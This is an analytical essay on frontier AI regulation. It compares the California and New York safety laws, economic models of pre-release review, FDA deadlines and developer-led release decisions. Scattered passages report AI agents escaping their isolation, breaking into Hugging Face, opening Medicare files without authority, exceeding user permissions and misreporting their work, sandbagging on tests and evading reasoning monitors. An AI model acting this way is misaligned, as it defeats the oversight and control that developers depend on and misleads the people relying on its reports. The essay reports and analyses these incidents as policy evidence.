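| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
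| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
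| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes, for those who work on critical risks | None in the act |

The public report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. These terms cover claims that customers can't check, but only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce them.

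California also forbids developers from retaliating against covered staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. The staff can often tell whether a published statement is true when outsiders can't. New York relies more on its new office, which can write further reporting rules and charges large developers for its costs. Developers must register with the office, but it has no power to judge a model.

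Neither law sets its own safety tests, so a developer with a demanding framework takes on duties that a developer with a vague one avoids. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Until then, the framework binds it more firmly than a voluntary promise would, because breaking the framework violates the law. But the maximum fine is only $1 million, about 17 hours of sales for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. In the earlier example, another month of testing cost a developer $30 million in lost business. If its framework required that month, it would save $29 million by skipping the testing and paying one maximum fine. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

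The public sees only part of what developers report. Public records laws in California and New York don't cover incident reports or summaries of internal risk. California will publish anonymised totals of incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Customers and insurers can't use anonymised totals to compare developers, so officials learn about incidents under these laws, but the process that Grossman and Milgrom described doesn't start.

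The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts if this markedly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the break-in.

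### Accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The group compared that rating with OpenAI's published framework and argued that the company had not implemented the safeguards it required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

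The accusation remains unproven, but it supports one part of the case for publication, since an outside group could make it only because both documents were public. However, a company that writes its own rules can write them loosely enough to defend almost any reading.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on laws older than SB 53. The state alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. News reports of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation and wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and order changes in how OpenAI works. Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. No court has ruled on the claims.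 OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

California had trouble getting information from OpenAI even with legal powers to demand it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the attorney general.

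### What developers publish in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, its properties and its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the drop does not measure how much any one company changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

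The large frontier developers scored in the middle. If unraveling worked well, IBM's openness would have pushed the others to follow. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies publish enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little by leading. That resembles B's position when publication is expensive.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The grades partly reflect disclosure. The experts rely heavily on public evidence, so a company that does careful work in secret can score badly. But the unraveling argument also depends on customers marking companies down for silence.

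Both indices came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they describe what companies published mostly by choice. Companies also released some models before their safety reports, or without a separate report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. SB 53 now forbids late reports for the models it covers, but a company may still avoid reporting by disputing whether a model is new or substantially changed.

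### The Medicare files in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, more than two months after the access. For at least ten days before then, OpenAI knew of the access but the government did not, and so could not protect its systems or warn anyone affected.

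Incident deadlines would have shortened only part of that delay. If both state laws had been in force and had covered the incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed well before 10 September, and so would California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August. But both periods start only when the developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident happened, so the weeks between June and August would not have counted. This also gives more time to a developer that monitors its agents poorly. The reports would have gone to American state officials, and neither law requires those officials to tell the victim.

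In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that address some of these gaps. According to National Law Review, they cover any significant action an agent takes without instructions that breaches its operator's controls, whether or not someone is hurt. The practices ask developers to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share near misses with the government. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to require that models be monitored during both training and testing for incidents that could expose a third party's confidential information. Such a duty would cover the weeks before August, when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done and so had nothing to report.

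## The case for a public reviewer who can refuse release

A developer that publishes everything it knows can still release a model that other people consider too dangerous. Supporters of public review want a government body to examine frontier models before release and have the power to block it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar power over medicines. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, however sure the company is that the drug is safe.

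### When the developer is too confident

People sincerely disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about it, while Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner, thinks such fears are overblown. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a government should do when a developer is more optimistic than society and nobody can observe how optimistic the developer is. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

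The model has one developer, *N* people and two periods. Each person who uses the AI gains from it, but each user also causes harm of unknown size to everyone. In the first period, the developer can release the AI to everyone or to a test group of *μ* users. A test reveals new information about the harm with probability (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users at which the test is certain to reveal it. The exponent *α* is less than 1, so the first users add the most to this probability. If *α* is 0.5, a test on a quarter of *κ* users has a 50% chance of revealing new information. After the first period, the developer can withdraw the AI, which stops its harm.

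In an example with invented numbers, one million people could each gain $100 per period from an AI product, and the developer collects all of that in the price. If the product is harmful, each user causes $450 of harm to other people per period; otherwise, they cause none. Society puts the chance that the product is harmful at 50%, so it expects $225 of harm per user, a net loss of $125. The developer puts the chance at 10%, so it expects $45 of harm. Releasing the product to 400,000 users is enough to reveal with certainty whether it is harmful, *α* is 0.5, and both periods count equally.

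Society would not want a full release at once, but it would want a test. Good news would allow a second-period release worth $100 million, and society sees a 50% chance that the product deserves it. The formula for the best test is

*μ* = (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)) × *κ*,

where *Λ* is the expected gain per person from good news divided by the expected loss on each test user. Here *Λ* is 50/125, or 0.4, and the best test has 100,000 users. It costs $12.5 million and has a 50% chance of giving an answer.

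| Rule | Users in the first period | Chance of an answer | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100% | −$250 million |
| Developer pays for harm after it happens | 1,000,000 | 100% | −$75 million |
| Ban | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| Developer pays for expected harm in advance | 324,000 | 90% | +$4.5 million |
| Limited test, then approval or withdrawal | 100,000 | 50% | +$12.5 million |

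Without any rule, the developer pays for none of the harm and sells to everyone in both periods, even if the product proves harmful. Making the developer pay for the damage afterwards helps only in the second period, when it would withdraw a harmful product. In the first period, it expects to earn $100 per user and pay $45 in damages, so it still releases to everyone.

Charging a developer for harm after release would work perfectly if the developer shared society's estimate of the risk and could pay in full. It fails if the developer can lose no more than its revenue. Even a developer that believed there was a 50% chance of $450 in harm would then expect to pay only $50 per user, and would release at once.

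The government could instead charge for expected harm in advance, at $225 per user. The developer would then lose $125 on each test user, as society does. But it is 90% sure of good news, so it overvalues the test and runs it on 324,000 people. A charge of $325 would reduce this to 100,000, but a developer that shared society's estimate would then test on only about 31,000. The government can't solve this by asking developers what they believe, because any developer could claim to be worried in order to pay the lower charge.

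A two-stage procedure avoids the difficulty. The government first caps the test at 100,000 users, and every developer fills the cap because it earns money on each user. The government then reviews the result and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The government needs its own estimate of the harm but not the developer's. If it expects from the start that the benefit will exceed the harm, it allows an immediate release, so low-risk products skip the test.

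### What the two-stage argument assumes

Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's beliefs, but the government may be wrong. If the developer's 10% estimate is correct, the two-stage procedure produces $50.5 million on average, about $95 million less than the $145 million from releasing the product immediately and withdrawing it if it proves harmful. If society's estimate is correct, the procedure produces about $88 million more than that alternative. The argument therefore depends on whether the government or the developer is more often right.

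Developers are probably too optimistic about their own releases, partly because they earn money from them. Also, when several developers could release the same ability, the one that does is usually the one with the highest opinion of it, as Bostrom and colleagues showed. Officials can be too cautious, because the public may blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but few people notice a useful product it kept off the market.

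It must also be possible to withdraw a released model. If a first release can't be undone, a test group has no value in the theoretical model, and the government compares expected benefit with expected harm only once. For AI models with downloadable weights, a government could still require a test on the developer's servers before anyone can download the weights.

A limited test can miss rare dangers. If one person in a million would use a model to attack a hospital, a random group of 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of including such a person. Trusted companies, which often receive early access, are even less likely to include one. Expert testers who deliberately look for dangerous uses can find some of the dangers that a limited test misses. Guerreiro and colleagues mention such testing but leave it out of their equations for simplicity.

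Developers sometimes limit a release without a government order, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. Guerreiro and colleagues regard that limited release as the kind of test their model predicts when a developer bears some of the harm. In the model, however, the developer starts testing only at a higher level of risk than society would choose, and it runs larger tests. The gap between the developer's choices and society's widens when a product harms its users in ways they overlook, such as weakening their memory, because they still pay full price and the developer loses no sales.

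### What changes when developers compete

The model has a single developer, so it has no race. A cap that applies to every rival would reduce the benefit of being first, because nobody could take the whole market during the test period. But developers could race to enter review instead. If the first to enter is also the first to win approval, each has a reason to submit an unfinished AI model. A waiting period would not fix this by itself, since in Qi's game it only postpones releases.

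Because rivals' models are similar, a government could use the first test result for both and spare society a second test. Each developer might then wait for the other to test first, as in the model by Choi and colleagues.

Rivalry can also reduce what a regulator learns from companies. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model a regulator who must decide whether to allow a new technology but can't judge it herself. The companies know how good each product would be and can recommend approval or rejection, but they can't prove what they know. One established company earns money from an existing product, and the newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. The company with the best product takes the whole market.

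If the established company is the only developer, its advice is reliable because it recommends approval only if the new product is better than the old one, which is also what the regulator wants. Once it has competitors, it also opposes good technology that would let a rival take its market. Newcomers have the opposite bias and recommend approval whenever they would win, whether or not their product is good for society. A cautious regulator therefore listens only to the established company.

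Suppose each company has a 50% chance of developing something better than the existing product, and the regulator approves only when the established company recommends it.

| Companies | Chance that at least one new product beats the old one | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As more companies compete, a good new product becomes more likely, but the regulator becomes less likely to approve it. If she instead approves by default and needs a reason to refuse, she makes the opposite error and approves products that are worse than the old one. She then refuses only if no newcomer asks for approval. With five companies, she would approve a new product in four fifths of the cases in which the best new product is worse than the old one.

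One remedy in the paper is to give the established company a temporary monopoly on the new technology, so that it gains from telling the truth. This can be an expensive way to get honest advice. Consider a company that expects to lose the market when the monopoly ends and values profits a tenth less for each year it must wait for them. A three-year monopoly would persuade it to tell the truth only if the new product earned at least 3.7 times as much as the old one. With a ten-year monopoly, the new product would need to earn about 1.5 times as much.

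The result also depends on how companies behave when they have nothing at stake. With three or more companies, they could all tell the truth, and the regulator could spot any one that lied because the others would contradict it. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because most of the companies would gain nothing by speaking.

Callander and Li also exclude technologies that allow small trials or hard evidence. A reviewer can run many tests on a frontier model directly, so for dangers that tests can detect, the paper is an argument for giving the reviewer its own testers and full access instead of having it rely on what companies say. Other dangers, such as Callander and Li's example of AI that supersedes humans, may appear only at a scale that no trial can reproduce. For those, the reviewer would still depend on the companies' advice.

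### Rules that let the developer do less

A reviewer must also decide which companies to examine, because many people use a frontier model through another company's product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

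In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the government now requires only the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will add the full 0.49 itself rather than leave the market. Final safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005.

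The damage can be larger when the developer has more bargaining power. If the developer kept 80% of the revenue, a requirement of 0.31 would lower final safety from 0.5 to 0.31. Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as each company gets a share of the revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist will lower final safety.

Safety requirements on both companies can help everyone. Suppose the split is equal, the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5, and the final product must reach 1. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without rules. The companies would not reach this outcome without the requirements, because the specialist would cut its investment once the developer had contributed.

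A weak rule can backfire only if the developer would otherwise invest in safety voluntarily, which it does here because customers pay for safety. If a danger falls on strangers and buyers ignore it, the developer would invest little anyway, so a weak rule would have little to reduce. The result is therefore more relevant to the safety of a hospital's diagnostic tool than to the risk that someone uses a model to build a weapon. In both cases, it supports examining the company that trained the model.

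### Reviews in the United States and Europe

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can report problems to a developer but can't refuse a release. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments.

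That instruction came days after President Trump signed executive order 14409, on 2 June. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sixty days to design a framework for reviewing models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The NSA and its partner agencies create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
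2. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen important systems.

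JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* places the order's thirty days before public release, but the order's text places them before release to trusted partners, so the public may get the model much later. An earlier draft reportedly allowed ninety days (TechTarget, 2026).

The other difference is whether the review is really voluntary. The order calls the framework voluntary and rules out reading it to authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considers the order voluntary only in form, because it sets up classified tests and a review period that the government manages. TechTarget warned that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. De Mooy thinks that developers comply because they expect resisting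 to hurt them more than complying would. The order therefore creates a review with no legal power to refuse release, though the government can pressure developers in other ways.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised it in August but had not published it. De Mooy says the White House intends to keep it secret. Outsiders therefore know the framework's outline from the order, but not its tests or threshold.

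In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and suitably skilled staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. She also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published rules on who qualifies. The lack of rules affects competition as well as safety, because a company with early access can use a model before its rivals can.

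The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model, either directly or through experts it appoints. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

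But developers do not need the European Commission's permission to release a model. Guerreiro and colleagues consider Europe closer than the United States to their two-stage procedure, because European law bans some uses and provides for supervised trials, which regulators call sandboxes. The Commission can order the withdrawal of a frontier model, as in the second stage of the procedure, but European law does not require the limited test that makes up the first stage.

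### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a frontier model without a published review procedure. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the government issued an export-control order that shut down the company's frontier models for nineteen days, according to De Mooy. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and governments normally use them for goods such as weapons and advanced chips. In the same period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks.

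The government had published no criteria for shutting down a model and no process for restoring it, so outsiders had no standard for judging the decision and Anthropic could not know what it had to fix. Universities, health systems and banks that had built services on Anthropic's models learned without warning that a government decision could shut those services down.

Critics of public review can cite the suspension as an example of how officials use a power to refuse release. Supporters can answer that the government already had this power, and that a law would force officials to explain how they use it. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Limited release and the fixed delay would give officials options between approval and an open-ended shutdown.

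An executive order alone can't create such a system, because it can rely only on powers that Congress has already granted. De Mooy notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow the government to compel developers to take part. One bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing.

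### Whether review deadlines cost safety

A review without a time limit can become a ban by default, so De Mooy wants developers to be free to release when the review period ends unless the government invokes a legal power. Drug regulation offers evidence on the effects of deadlines. In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for accepting deadlines. The agency had to decide 90% of standard applications within twelve months, later reduced to ten, and priority applications had a six-month limit. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics at the time objected that the fees would make the agency depend on the companies it regulated.

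Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of the deadlines in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They collected approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, a period that included four decades without deadlines. They found that approvals had begun to bunch just before the deadlines, and they compared the later safety record of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of other drugs.

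The drugs approved near a deadline had more safety problems. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons (the number withdrawn divided by the number not withdrawn) were 5.5 times as high as in the comparison group. Their odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, were 4.4 times as high.

The FDA disputed the data. According to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008), Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said its staff had tried and failed to confirm the numbers and that their own figures were "considerably different".

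Carpenter then published his data and a corrected analysis. He admitted that he and his co-authors had omitted four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Analysis | Safety problems, drugs approved near a deadline | Safety problems, other drugs |
|---|---|---|
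| Original | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages imply an odds ratio of about 3.4, down from about 5.3 with the original figures. The gap remains, but it is based on roughly thirteen drugs with problems in one group and eleven in the other. With so few cases, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8 through chance alone.

Apart from chance, the result could also arise because reviewers approve easy cases quickly, so the drugs still waiting near a deadline may be riskier to begin with. In that case, they would have had more problems even if the FDA had taken another year, unless reviewers had used the extra time to find those problems.

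*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a larger analysis and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) objected that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs and that its data contained clear errors. The bunching seems well established, but the evidence that deadlines cause unsafe approvals is weaker.

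Suppose a deadline did cause the whole ten-point gap, raising the chance of a serious safety problem by ten percentage points, and that it brought each release forward by a month. It would then do more good than harm only if the benefit of a month of earlier use were greater than a tenth of the harm from a serious problem. That could easily be true of an ordinary product, but it would not be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

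De Mooy's rule would probably put reviewers under more pressure than the FDA's deadlines do. A drug company can't start selling when the FDA misses a deadline, but under her rule an AI developer could release its model unless officials had found a legal ground to stop it. Reviewers would have thirty days instead of ten months. They might use their legal powers too readily to gain time, or let a model through because they had not finished testing it.

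More reviewers would reduce that pressure, but a legislature can set a deadline without paying for them. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that Andrew von Eschenbach, then head of the FDA, warned that the agency's other duties might suffer because a new 180-day limit for answering petitions about generic drugs came with no extra resources. Outside advice may also help. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, cites one study which found that drugs with a larger share of favourable advisory committee votes were more likely to be approved, and were approved sooner.

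The deadline would also matter less if it applied only to the first stage of a two-stage procedure. Officials still unsure on day thirty could approve a limited release, and the developer would start earning money while the officials collected evidence for the decision on full release.

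## The case for leaving release to each developer

Defenders of company discretion argue that each developer should write and apply its own release rules, because an official with thirty days to examine a model starts out knowing much less about it than the people who trained it. One defender, the venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

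### What a developer can do that a regulator can't

A developer has watched the model throughout its training, knows which tests went wrong and has seen its own staff use the model for real work. Outsiders get only part of this information, and even the assessors OpenAI let into the company in November can't read the staff's internal messages. An engineer who notices odd behaviour in a model can design a new test the same day, but an official has to hear about the behaviour first.

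A developer can also act within hours, without waiting for a regulator to discover a problem, prove it or order a pause. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent training on a search task found a gap in the system that cut it off from the internet, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

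A company's own rules can also allow options between full release and refusal. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security specialists access to abilities that it withholds from the public. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that for that model, which followed in November, OpenAI planned to limit the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to an even smaller group. An official could order such arrangements too, and De Mooy's proposals include a limited release. But the developer runs the accounts, so it can widen or cut off a user's access at once.

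Separate rules also let companies learn from each other. If one developer's procedure is clumsy, its rivals need not copy it, whereas a mistake in a law binds everyone until the legislature corrects it. This advantage is smaller when the mistake is a dangerous release, because the release harms people who had no say in the rule. The developer with the most lenient rule can also release what all the others would hold back, as in the model by Bostrom and colleagues.

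### OpenAI's process after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tightened its process after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and described the revised process in November. In its safety reviews, OpenAI looks for different evidence at each of the three stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence that OpenAI looks for | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Signs throughout training that the model behaves as intended | Isolation and monitoring |
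| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions, replays of earlier programming sessions, and tests of how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour | The model's own training, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring |
| General release | Customers and their systems | Further safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders | The same training and filters, with investigation of suspicious users afterwards |

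OpenAI applies its tightest isolation to research, although no customer can use the model at that stage. The model has not finished its safety training, and it performs a huge number of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also run models in larger groups than customers do. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI looks for gaps in the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

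A central system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started checking, so a faster switch would have helped only if someone gave the order quickly. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that the company's Safety Advisory Group reads before a release. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report assesses whether the protections work. The group judges how much risk remains and then advises the leadership, which can overrule it. OpenAI writes only that the group "may" review decisions to move a model from one stage to the next, so a model can apparently enter internal use without the group's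 approval. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the group decides if staff disagree.

OpenAI takes on part of the burden of proof in its governance framework. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. It also regards a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. When it accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might stop holding. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is still a "holistic judgment", so two careful people could disagree about the same results.

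OpenAI had advantages over an outside reviewer, including close knowledge of its models, but it still left a security gap that its agents used. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other left messages in an internal service for distributing software components, and used the same service to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

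### Models that developers held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that is careful about its limits can also become lazy and give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* calls the decision a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety.

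The decision cost OpenAI the sales of an improved model, but it still had a flagship to sell because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. The faults also mattered directly to customers, since a business does not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to wait, as well as the public attention that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The case is weaker evidence of how a developer would handle a danger its customers never notice, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

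Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported test results for the next version. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found the new model better than the shelved one in this respect, but outsiders can't compare the two because they never had access to GPT-6.1.

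The same results weaken the argument that the developer knows best. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them than it could have. In some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI relies on monitoring at every stage. If models keep getting better at recognising tests and evading monitors, a developer will learn less from its own tests.

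Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026, is stronger evidence of restraint. The company withheld the model from the public because it was too good at finding software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners early access so that they could look for flaws first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly found and fixed 271 flaws before the public release, about ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6 (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle's Gambit*).

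Anthropic bore the cost of this delay, while Firefox users who had never bought anything from it received part of the benefit. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a loss to protect outsiders. Anthropic may also have gained, since a company that repairs its software with a model has a reason to keep paying for that model. Anthropic could wait because it had a lead of several months, whereas a developer level with its rivals would have risked losing customers. Anthropic also chose the partners, and so decided whose software would be protected first.

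### Deadlines for repairing software flaws

Security researchers had to decide when to release dangerous information long before Glasswing. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor (the program's maker) privately and publishes the flaw later. Publication warns users but also shows attackers where to look. Arora, Telang and Xu analysed the best delay in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a coordinator sets a date for publication and the vendor decides when to release a fix. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so without pressure it typically releases the fix later than would be best for everyone.

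An invented example shows how a deadline changes this. Suppose a patch finished in *τ* days costs the vendor $36 million divided by *τ*, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know of it do $10,000 of damage a day. After publication, the damage rises to $90,000 a day until the patch is ready. The vendor bears a quarter of all damage.

| Date of publication | Day on which the vendor patches | Cost of the patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
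|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 40 | $0.9 million | $3.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Day 30 | 40 | $0.9 million | $1.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Day 60 | 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Day 90 | 90 | $0.4 million | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Never | 120 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 120 days to patch the flaw, because until then each extra day saves it more on the patch than it loses from attacks. A 60-day deadline halves that time. A deadline before day 40 does harm, because the flaw is published before the vendor can sensibly finish the patch, and attackers can use it in the meantime. The best policy is therefore to set a deadline, but not an immediate one. The software industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

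Evidence on patch times supports the claim that vendors respond to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), a study of records of real flaws by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, found that disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. However, faster patches do not prove that users are safer. Landolt and colleagues cite work by Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better.

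A private warning gives the vendor a head start only if attackers don't find the flaw first. Users also need time to install a patch before attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the patch fixed. AI makes both conditions less likely to hold. Many people can use models to find the same flaw at once with little effort, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

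### A race between defenders and attackers

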